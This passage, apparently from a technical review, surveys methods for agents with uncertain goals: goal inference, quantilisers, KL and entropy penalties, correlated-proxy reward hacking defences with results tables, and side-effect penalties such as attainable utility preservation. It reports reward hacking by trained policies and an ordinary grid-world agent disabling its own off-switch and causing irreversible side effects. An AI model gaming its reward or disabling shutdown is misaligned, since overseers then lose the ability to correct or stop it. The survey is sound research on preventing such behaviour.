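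Researchers have tested explicable plans on people. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), 13 people watched videos of a robot building towers of blocks and scored two plans for each of eight problems. Their judgements agreed with the proposed measure, and they found the method's plans easier to understand. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports an online study in which researchers led 60 people to believe that traffic was light, then had them follow a taxi's schedule. Their belief shifted towards heavy traffic as they watched. A planner that allowed for this shift produced a more efficient schedule that was still explicable. Such shifts could be a problem for expectation alignment, which treats the human model as fixed, because a person who has watched the robot for a few minutes or heard one of its questions may no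 longer hold the beliefs the robot attributes to them.

### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) replace the single known human model with a set of possible ones. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that every route crosses the river and passes through the city centre. If the tourist wants to see those places, they won't mention it, because seeing them seems unavoidable.

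Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. The robot collects the bottlenecks of every human model in the set and treats each as something the person may want. It then works out which of them it can visit on a single trip, and plans its questions to ask as few as possible on average. It asks first about bottlenecks it can't reach. The task is impossible if the person wants any of these, and the robot can't rule that out without asking.

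On 8 × 8 grids, this strategy needed about 3.2 questions in every environment. Asking about every bottleneck took about 11.6 questions in three of the four environments and 3.2 in the fourth. The preparatory calculation took more than five minutes. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials per configuration and left user studies to future work.

The method needs a reasonably small set of human models. For almost any state, someone could imagine a world in which every route passes through it, so a robot that allowed for every possible belief would have to consider almost every state. The method also looks only for things the person thinks are inevitable, so no list of bottlenecks would include the shopkeeper's broken glass, which she thinks is impossible.

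A robot may not need a complete model of a person's beliefs to notice that one of them could be dangerously wrong. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) lists the conditions that an instruction depends on and flags each one that the human seems to assume but the robot can't verify. In the storeroom example, one condition might be that nothing in the boxes is fragile. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) sorts false beliefs by whether they are about objects or actions, and whether they are general or specific to the current scene. "The robot can climb ladders" is a general belief about actions, and "the robot has seen the glass on the top shelf" is a specific one about objects. Such a checklist covers only the kinds of mistake its designers anticipated.

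Another approach is to change the surroundings so that the false belief matters less. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, imagine someone who asks a robot to water plants and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose instead, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. They count the facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot produces. Since they don't know which plan the person has in mind, they calculate the smallest and largest possible difference over all pairs of plans. They then look for the fewest changes to the scene that reduce the smallest difference to zero and keep the largest within a limit. They published the work in March 2026 as *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*.

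This method requires no questions, but it can call for drastic changes. The largest difference covers every plan that would work, however roundabout, so the only way to lower it is to remove the hose rather than move it further away. The method still requires a model of what the person believes.

### Language models as the agent

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), Sikes and Sreedharan applied the goal-alignment problem to language models. They generated 500 planning problems in which the person had two to four false beliefs about the starting state and the agent had received only part of the goal. They gave the language model the person's plan, both versions of the problem and the partial goal, and asked it to name the full goal.

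None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about their habits, because the prompts told them to give the answer outright. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another language model, which knew the full goal, played the human. For two of the models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, the table compares how often they named exactly the right goal under one pair of matching prompts:

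| Model and problems | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stacking blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma, average of five kinds of problem | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen, planetary rovers | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen, average of five kinds of problem | 29% | 24% |

Questions helped Gemma on average but made Qwen worse. One reason may be that the answers made the models more likely to add goals the person didn't have. Qwen did this in 11% of its responses without questions and 36% with them. Both are small open models, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

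The simulated human was also a poor substitute for a real one. Sometimes it listed the whole goal, which left nothing to infer. At other times it answered that there were no goals beyond those already listed, even though the model had access to only some of them. It lacked a real user's false beliefs about the robot, which might lead the user to misunderstand the question just as they led the user to leave something out of the instruction.

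## Staying close to behaviour already trusted

The methods so far need a set of candidate goals or a model of what a person believes. An agent can work without either if it has a record of behaviour that people have found acceptable. The shopkeeper's past assistants may never have explained what she wants, but the way they cleared storerooms reflects much of it, including things nobody mentioned. A robot that copied them would do about as much harm as they did, but it would also work no better. Several methods let the robot score higher on the stated goal while limiting how far it departs from a *reference policy*, here the assistants' behaviour.

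### Sampling from the best of the trusted actions

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, quotes her example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution $p(a)$ over actions and a fraction $q$. It then does the following:

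1. Rank the actions by the stated goal.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities under $p$ add up to $q$. If the last one would overshoot, keep only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability kept.

With $q = 1$ the agent copies the trusted distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it behaves more and more like a maximiser. Step 3 divides the kept probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to one. An action's new probability $Q(a)$ therefore never exceeds $p(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

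$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. For example, suppose one trusted action in 1,000 causes 1,000 units of harm and the rest cause none. The trusted distribution has an expected harm of 1, so with $q = 0.1$ the bound is 10. The quantiliser reaches this bound if the stated goal ranks the harmful action in the top tenth, because that action's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A maximiser would cause 1,000 units of harm if the goal ranked that action first.

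The agent doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, and no other rule with the same guarantee can score higher on the stated goal. A guarantee that covers every possible harm must cover the case where a single action causes all of it, so it must cap each action's probability at $p(a)/q$. Under those caps, the agent scores highest by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability, as the quantiliser does.

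Suppose past assistants in the storeroom chose Fast in 5% of rooms, Careful in 80% and Leave in 15%. The robot's stated goal is G1, and the harm is the robot's regret if the shopkeeper wants G3.

| $q$ | Fast, Careful, Leave | Value under G1 | Regret under G3 | Bound on that regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, 80%, 15% | 5.45 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 10%, 90%, 0% | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 8 | 4 | 11.5 |
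| 0.05 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 7 | 23 |

The regret stays well below the bound when $q$ is small, because Careful already has a probability of 80% and can't become ten times as likely. At $q = 0.05$ the robot always picks Fast, just as a maximiser would, so the record gives no protection if one assistant in twenty took the dangerous short cut.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The usual source would be a record of what people did, or a model trained to imitate them. Either can leave out the reasons for their choices. Perhaps the assistants chose Fast only when the boxes held tinned food. If the record doesn't mention the contents, the robot learns that Fast has a probability of 5% in any room. The assistants would never have rushed in a room full of glass, but with $q = 0.1$ the robot rushes there half the time. The theorem still holds, but it compares the robot with its estimate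 of the assistants' behaviour, not with how they would actually behave.

An imitation model also makes mistakes. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action no assistant ever took, and that action ranks first under the stated goal, the quantiliser raises the probability to 1 in 100.

Over repeated decisions, the ratio stays the same if each decision can do harm only by itself. For 1,000 decisions of the kind above, the expected harm is 1,000 under the trusted distribution and at most 10,000 under the quantiliser. The ratio can get much worse when harm requires a sequence of actions. Suppose a disaster requires ten risky steps in a row, and a person takes each one independently with probability 10%. The person causes the disaster once in 10 billion attempts on average. A robot that applies $q = 0.1$ separately at each step may take all ten with probability 1.

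The robot could instead apply the rule once, to whole plans. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely, so the disaster happens at most once in a billion attempts. But the robot also selects only once, and its work as a whole will look like a person's work on a good day.

Google DeepMind took the view in 2025 that limiting optimisation reduces performance too much. The size of the loss depends on how rare good actions are in the trusted distribution. If one trusted plan in ten is very good, $q = 0.1$ is enough to find one. If only one plan in a million solves the problem, the agent needs a $q$ of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the bound on harm grows to a million times the trusted level. Limiting optimisation is therefore least useful on problems people can hardly ever solve themselves, which are the ones where they most want a machine's help.

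### Entropy and KL penalties as protection against an adversary

Reinforcement learning often sets a softer limit by adding a term to the objective that rewards random behaviour or penalises departures from a reference policy. The usual measure of randomness is the entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that adding entropy to the reward is equivalent to maximin against an adversary who may alter the reward in a particular way. For a single state with reward $R(a)$,

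$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(a)] + H(\pi) \;=\; \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(a) - \ln h(a)\big]$$

where the adversary can choose any probability distribution $h$ over the actions. The average of $-\ln h(a)$ under $\pi$ equals $H(\pi)$ plus the *KL divergence* from $\pi$ to $h$, a measure of how much two distributions differ. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when they are equal, so the adversary does best by setting $h = \pi$, and only the entropy remains. Over many steps, the adversary chooses a distribution for every state.

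The policy is therefore robust to every reward of the form $R(a) - \ln h(a)$. Each action gets a bonus of $-\ln h(a)$, and the adversary gives the smallest bonuses to the actions the agent takes most. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, one action is worth 2 and the other 1. An agent that always takes the first gets no bonus in the worst case and scores 2. With the entropy term, the agent takes the first action 73% of the time. The adversary's bonuses are then 0.31 and 1.31, so both actions are worth 2.31 and the agent scores 2.31 in the worst case.

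This robustness can be of very little use. If the storeroom robot maximises G1 plus entropy, it still picks Fast 98% of the time. The set of altered rewards includes a version of G3 with 16 points added to every action, so Fast scores 10, Careful 16 and Leave 17. With those points added, a robot that picks Fast appears to be doing well. Maximin depends on each reward's zero point, and the entropy term sets those zero points regardless of what the shopkeeper would mind.

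The same argument works for a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$, with weight $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(a) - \beta \ln\frac{h(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]$$

If $d(a)$ is the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of action $a$, the possible cuts are those for which

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{d(a)/\beta} = 1$$

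Some cuts may be negative, which means the adversary raises those rewards. No cut can exceed $\beta \ln(1/\pi_0(a))$. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary can cut the reward of an action that the reference policy takes once in 1,000 times by at most 6.9 points.

A loss of 1,000 from such an action is far outside this set. Suppose the stated goal gives the harmful action 10 points and every other action 0. The best policy under the KL penalty makes each action's probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$, so it takes the harmful action 96% of the time, for an expected loss of about 957. The quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has an expected loss of 10. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so making an action almost a thousand times as likely lowers the agent's score by just 6.4 points.

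Eysenbach and Levine also give entropy a second justification, for an agent that doesn't know its task. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar otherwise. An agent that always tries the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one. The policy with the fewest expected attempts chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it tries the left jar 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. An agent learns this policy by maximising expected reward plus entropy, where the reward for choosing a jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The result assumes that the agent forgets its failures. An agent that remembered them would try the left jar first and then the right, and would need 1.1 attempts on average.

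### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a stated reward's accuracy by how well it tracks the intended reward in ordinary use. Let $R_S$ be the stated reward and $R_I$ the intended one. Write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over the reference policy's visits, with the visitation frequencies scaled to add up to one. The two rewards are $r$-correlated if

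$$\mathbb{E}_0\left[\frac{R_S - \bar R_S}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{R_I - \bar R_I}{\sigma_I}\right] = r$$

where the bars and sigmas are the means and standard deviations over the same visits. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and Laidlaw and colleagues require it to be positive. It places no limit on how far the two rewards differ in states the reference policy never visits.

They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a stated reward and earning less of the intended reward than the reference policy does. An agent that earns only a small part of the intended reward it could have earned is not hacking by this definition if it still earns more than the reference policy.

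Their remedy, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

$$J(\pi, R_S) - \sigma_S\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_0\big[(L-1)^2\big], \qquad L(s,a) = \frac{f^\pi(s,a)}{f^{0}(s,a)}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward per visit, and $L$ is the ratio of how often the new policy makes each visit to how often the reference policy does. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 1%, and is otherwise unchanged, $\chi^2$ is about 3.6. Because the penalty compares visits and not only actions, it also increases when a single action, such as locking the shop door, changes everything afterwards. It is also much stricter about rare events than a KL penalty. In the example of the costly action, the KL divergence was 6.4, while the square root of $\chi^2$ would be about 30.

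### The worst reward that fits the correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) turns the same assumption into a maximin problem, in which an adversary picks the intended reward from all those with correlation $r$ to the stated one.

The adversary's best choice has a simple formula. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the stated one $P$. Any intended reward with the right correlation is then

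$$R_I = r\,P + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

where $U$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The adversary controls only $U$.

Let $g$ be the new policy's average of $P$, which is its gain on the stated reward over the reference policy. The ratio $L$ splits in a similar way, into $1 + gP + W$, where $W$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with $P$. It is the part of the change in behaviour that the stated reward doesn't account for. Since the parts are uncorrelated, $\chi^2 = g^2 + \mathbb{E}_0[W^2]$. The policy's intended value is

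$$\mathbb{E}_0[L\,R_I] = r\,g + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_0[W U]$$

The adversary makes the last term as low as possible by pointing $U$ in exactly the opposite direction to $W$. The worst case is therefore

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

The reference policy's value is 0 on this scale, so the formula gives a lower bound on the new policy's true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the intended reward. The formula applies only if the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy never goes.

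With $r = 0.6$, a policy with a gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2 has a guarantee of $0.6 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$, so it might do worse than the reference policy. A policy closer to the reference, with a gain of 0.6 and a $\chi^2$ of 0.5, has a guarantee of $0.36 - 0.8 \times 0.37 \approx 0.06$.

For a policy with a positive gain $g$, the guarantee is positive exactly when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. On the normalised scale, ORPO's objective is positive under the same condition. The two methods therefore agree on which policies are sure to beat the reference policy, but they may rank those policies differently. For example, when $r = 0.6$, a policy with a gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1 scores 0.20 under ORPO, and one with a gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 4.8 scores 0.25, so ORPO ranks the second higher. Their guarantees are 0.60 and 0.48, so max-min ranks the first higher, and that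 policy departs from the reference policy only as far as its gain requires.

The condition also applies to a quantiliser that makes a single choice, for which $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$. With $q = 0.1$, $\chi^2$ is 9. If the stated values follow a bell curve under the trusted distribution, the quantiliser's gain is then about 1.75, and it is sure to improve on that distribution only if the correlation $r$ is above 0.81. With $q = 0.5$, $r$ only needs to be above 0.60.

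### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies on a faulty stated reward in five simulated tasks and then scored them by the intended reward. They compared max-min with ORPO. Both need an estimate of $L$, which comes from a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. In ORPO's original code, this network's error in the traffic task stayed at about 1.4, the score for guessing. The researchers therefore added a version of ORPO that trains the network more thoroughly. The table gives the intended reward, for which higher is better:

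| Task | Fault in the stated reward | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better trained | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Rewards speed in place of short journeys | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Insulin dosing | Counts the patient's costs, not health | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,300 | −48,200 |
| Watering tomatoes | Adds a bonus for reaching a sprinkler | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
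| Language model replies | Comes from a much smaller reward model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not tested | 16.32 |

ORPO did better than max-min on three of the five tasks, but on the pandemic task it did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Max-min always beat the reference policy.

The next table gives the worst case over all intended rewards with the assumed correlation, leaving out any visits that the reference policy never makes:

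| Task | Assumed $r$ | ORPO | ORPO, better trained | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model replies | 0.4 | −1.8 | not tested | −0.1 |

Max-min improves greatly on ORPO on the first two tasks. But a policy that copied the reference would score 0 on this measure, so none of the trained policies is guaranteed to do better than the reference policy. A perfect max-min optimiser would never end below 0. On the first three tasks, training began from the reference policy and made the worst case worse. The shortfall may arise because the convergence proof guarantees only a stationary point and the estimates of $L$ are imperfect. The policies did well on the actual intended rewards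 because those were much milder than the worst ones the adversary could find.

The method did better in a further test on the traffic and pandemic tasks. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations and averaged each policy's score over them. Max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and the reference policy had the lowest average throughout.

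### When the features are wrong

An adversary that can choose any reward may choose an absurd one. Liu, Sun and Zheng's linear version allows only non-negative weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This makes the worst case less extreme, and people can read the adversary's weights to see which features the policy might be exploiting. The linear version also scored higher on the intended reward than max-min on both tasks where the researchers tried it, with −675 for traffic and −9.9 for the pandemic.

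Its advantage depends on having the right features. The researchers calculated each policy's worst case over weighted sums of the stated reward's features, and then over the intended reward's features, which include one that training never used:

| Task and method | Worst case, stated features | Worst case, intended features |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Traffic, max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 |
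| Pandemic, linear max-min | 0.65 | −0.17 |
| Pandemic, max-min | −1.11 | −1.11 |

With the stated features, the linear policies are guaranteed to beat the reference policy. This guarantee fails on both tasks when the features change, and on the traffic task the linear version does worse than ordinary max-min. Omitting a consideration is one of the most common faults in a stated goal, and the linear version also excludes that consideration from the adversary's choices.

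### Using disagreement as a warning

Another approach is to train several reward models and rely on what they have in common. On the language model task, Liu, Sun and Zheng averaged the scores of five models trained from the same small network on the same data with different random seeds. The resulting policy earned an intended reward of 16.12, barely above the reference policy's 15.97 and below both ORPO and max-min. It had the highest score on the stated reward, which suggests that it was exploiting errors the five models shared. Its worst case was also lower than max-min's. Taking the lowest of the five scores would be a stronger use of the ensemble than averaging and closer to maximin, but it wouldn't reveal an error common to all five.

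Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's score where estimates disagree. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$. Three simulated annotators also rate the reward, and their ratings have standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The agent then picks the action with the highest

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

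where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the discount.

Singha tested this in a grid world with a goal worth 10 and a trap that appears to be worth 4 but is harmful. Ordinary Q-learning visited the trap 16.2 times per episode, while the discounting agent almost never did. Measuring the disagreement without acting on it hardly helped, with 13.5 visits. Discounting based on the value estimates alone resulted in 4 visits, and discounting based on the annotators alone resulted in 9. The discounting agent's true return was still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8, so it had learned to avoid the trap but still did the task poorly.

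The test was easier than a real one because the annotators' disagreement marked the trap's location. Singha had programmed one annotator to find the trap moderately appealing and another to rate it erratically. If all the annotators had liked the trap equally, $\sigma_h$ would have been zero there. The method assumes that people disagree most where the stated reward is most wrong, but everyone may overlook the same thing, just as Alice and her colleagues might all have forgotten about lava.

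The formula also fails when values are negative, because dividing a loss by a larger number makes it smaller. Suppose one action is known to be worth −3, and another averages −10 with enough disagreement to make the denominator 5. The second action scores −2, so the agent prefers it. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty grows assumes a positive mean. A designer could instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. This avoids the problem, but Singha notes that it can cut off learning when uncertainty is high.

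### Choosing the correlation

Nobody can calculate the correlation $r$ between the stated and intended rewards without knowing the intended one. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the one that led to the best worst case. This needs no access to the intended reward, and every value they kept led to a policy that beat the reference. But the worst case usually looks better when $r$ is higher, because a higher correlation leaves the adversary less freedom, so this method can favour a value above the true correlation.

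The choice of value matters a great deal. Max-min earned less intended reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases, which covered nine values on each of the four tasks other than the language model. On the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement. The researchers suggest starting with a moderate value of around that size, but on the pandemic and insulin tasks those values did much worse than the reference policy.

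They also suggest estimating $r$ by having someone score a sample of the reference policy's visits according to the intended goal. Suppose 100 independent scores give an estimate of 0.6. The usual 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.46 to 0.71. At 0.46, the modest policy's guarantee falls from +0.06 to about −0.06, so even a fairly large sample can't settle whether the policy is safe to use. Another proposal, which they leave to later work, is to minimise the largest regret over all values of $r$.

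Rare disasters make $r$ much harder to estimate. In the earlier example, the reference policy takes an action once in 1,000 times that reduces the intended reward by 1,000. If the stated reward omits this loss but is otherwise perfect, with a standard deviation of 1, the true correlation is only about 0.03, because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variation in the intended reward. A sample of 100 visits has a 90% chance of missing the disaster, which would give an estimate of exactly $r = 1$. The penalty would then disappear and the agent would maximise the stated reward, even though the guarantee with the true $r$ rules out almost every change in behaviour.

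### What the reference policy leaves out

Even the right correlation gives no information about places the reference policy never goes. In theory, an adversary can make rewards there arbitrarily low, which should keep the agent away, but in practice the second network has to detect such places. It flagged none on the pandemic and insulin tasks, and Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect it may have missed them.

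In a direct count on the tomato task, the better-trained version of ORPO made about three unfamiliar visits in 100,000, and max-min made about one. ORPO's worst case elsewhere was better by 0.28. Max-min is therefore the safer choice only if an unfamiliar visit could lower the intended reward by more than about 13,500 standard deviations. A loss that large is unrealistic in the tomato task, but it might be realistic for an agent that can do permanent damage.

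A poor reference policy makes every guarantee less useful, because each one compares the agent with that policy. If the shopkeeper's past assistants broke a tenth of her stock, a robot that is sure to do no worse may still break a tenth of it. A very consistent reference policy can leave the robot with nothing better to imitate. If the assistants always moved one box at a time, their record contains no evidence about other methods. On the tomato task, the researchers had the reference policy act at random 10% of the time so that the agent could improve on it. Asking the shopkeeper's assistants to do the same would be risky, because random actions could break the glass around them.

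## Keeping other goals achievable

An agent that doesn't know the intended goal can try to avoid changes that put many possible goals out of reach. In a shop, for example, it would take more care to avoid breaking glass than muddling a shelf, because the shopkeeper can re-sort the shelf but can't unbreak the glass. The agent needs no record of trusted behaviour, but it does need a measure of which goals are still achievable. Some measures lead the agent to undo useful work, obstruct other people or gather power.

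### The value of a larger menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, when they know their own tastes better. Suppose a diner books a restaurant in the morning and picks a dish in the evening, with a 60% chance of a light appetite and a 40% chance of a large one:

| Dish | Light appetite | Large appetite |
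|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 2 |
| Steak | 4 | 10 |
| Soup | 6 | 7 |

A restaurant that serves only salad is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$, and one that serves only steak is worth 6.4. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the diner can have the better dish in either case. In general, if taste $s$ has probability $p_s$ and utility $u_s$, the value of menu $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

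Kreps proved that, with finitely many items, a complete and transitive ranking of menus has this form exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Adding items never makes a menu worse.
- If adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings no benefit after the menu has grown in other ways.

Soup raises the value of the salad-only menu from 6.8 to 8.8, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has both salad and steak. By the second condition, soup would still add nothing if that menu also had fish.

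Flexibility is valuable here only because the diner learns something before choosing. If the diner learned nothing first, the menu of salad and steak would be worth 6.8, the same as salad alone. Learning its goal before starting likewise raised the storeroom robot's average from 4 to 6.33.

Choices between menus don't reveal how likely each taste is, because standard models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs (Sadowski, 2013, *Contingent preference for flexibility*). For example, every menu keeps its value if the chance of a large appetite falls from 40% to 20%, the utilities in the large-appetite column double, and those in the other column shrink by a quarter. A robot choosing between candidate goals has the same difficulty telling a likely goal from one with large utilities. Ahn and Sarver showed that observing what people later pick from their menus can identify both the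 probabilities and the utilities.

Some people, such as a dieter who avoids restaurants with good cakes, prefer a smaller menu. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) relaxes both of Kreps's conditions, which allows such preferences. The shopkeeper may likewise want the robot to have fewer options than it could use.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

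*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing a goal as a game with several rounds. The designer states a goal, the agent pursues it, and the designer corrects the goal after seeing what went wrong. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something needed to achieve the corrected goal.

Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the value it could achieve under auxiliary goal $i$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

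$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the stated goal and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to display some vases, to pack them, and to reach the back wall. If the robot does nothing for a step, it could still score 10, 8 and 2 on these goals. Sweeping the shelf changes these scores to 0, 0 and 3, so the changes total 19 and the penalty is 19/20, or 0.95. Wrapping the vases changes them to 9, 8 and 3, for a penalty of 0.1. If the stated goal gives 1 for sweeping and 0.6 for wrapping, and $\lambda$ is 1, the robot scores 0.05 for sweeping and 0.5 for wrapping.

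The designer doesn't have to think of specific things to protect, such as vases. In the experiments, each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the achievable values of different goals rise and fall together.

Breaking a vase rules out half of all possible arrangements of a room, because each arrangement with the vase intact has a counterpart with it broken. The arrangement that best satisfies a random goal has a 50% chance of being in the lost half. With five random goals, there is a 97% chance that at least one can no longer be satisfied as well as before. But an indelible scratch on the floor also rules out half of all arrangements. Random goals are therefore useful for detecting permanent changes, but they are a poor way to judge which changes matter.

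The drop in value can also be tiny in a large world, because the second-best arrangement for a goal may be nearly as good as the best. If 1,000 arrangements are equally accessible and their rewards are random, losing half of them lowers the best available reward from 0.999 to 0.998 on average.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 points, in a score it never saw, for causing a particular side effect. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. An AUP agent with a model of its world achieved the best possible outcome in all five.

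The agent never finished when the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was above 1. These episodes ended when the agent reached its target, after which it could achieve none of the auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore brought a penalty of $\lambda$ and a net reward of $1-\lambda$, which is negative for $\lambda > 1$.

### A vase in the robot's path

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options by counting states. Let $n$ be the number of steps the agent needs to reach a state from where it is, and $n'$ the number it would need from a baseline, such as where it would be if it had done nothing. *Relative reachability* is the average, over all states, of

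$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}\right)$$

Suppose a vase stands on the robot's shortest route. The robot can occupy six positions and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 12 states. If we ignore travel time by setting $\gamma$ to 1, breaking the vase makes six of the 12 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Walking round the vase incurs no penalty. AUP would also penalise the breakage, by an amount that depends on its auxiliary goals.

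The *future tasks* method treats side effects as a problem because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for being able to complete a random later task, where each task is to reach some state. With a baseline, the reward for each task is $\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$. In the example, the robot gets an average reward of 1 if it walks round the vase and 0.5 if it breaks the vase.

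The two methods create the same incentives when nothing happens by chance, because

$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}\right) = \gamma^{n'} - \min\left(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

and the robot can't change $\gamma^{n'}$. One method penalises what the agent loses and the other rewards what it keeps.

An older approach rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This also protects the vase, but it fails when the task requires something irreversible. An agent that must break eggs to make an omelette loses all of this reward at the first egg. After that, the reward gives it no reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

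Counting states penalizes repeated damage less and less. With many vases, breaking the first rules out half of all states, the second a quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth, so the penalty soon becomes negligible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from people. AUP's denominator also helps because it shrinks as the agent loses options. If AUP had one auxiliary goal for reaching each state, every breakage would receive the same penalty of 0.5.

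Krakovna and colleagues compared the methods in five grid worlds in 2020. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode:

| Added reward | Taking a diner's sushi | Breaking a vase | Trapping a box | Trapping boxes, two-box puzzle | Trapping boxes, three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
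| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
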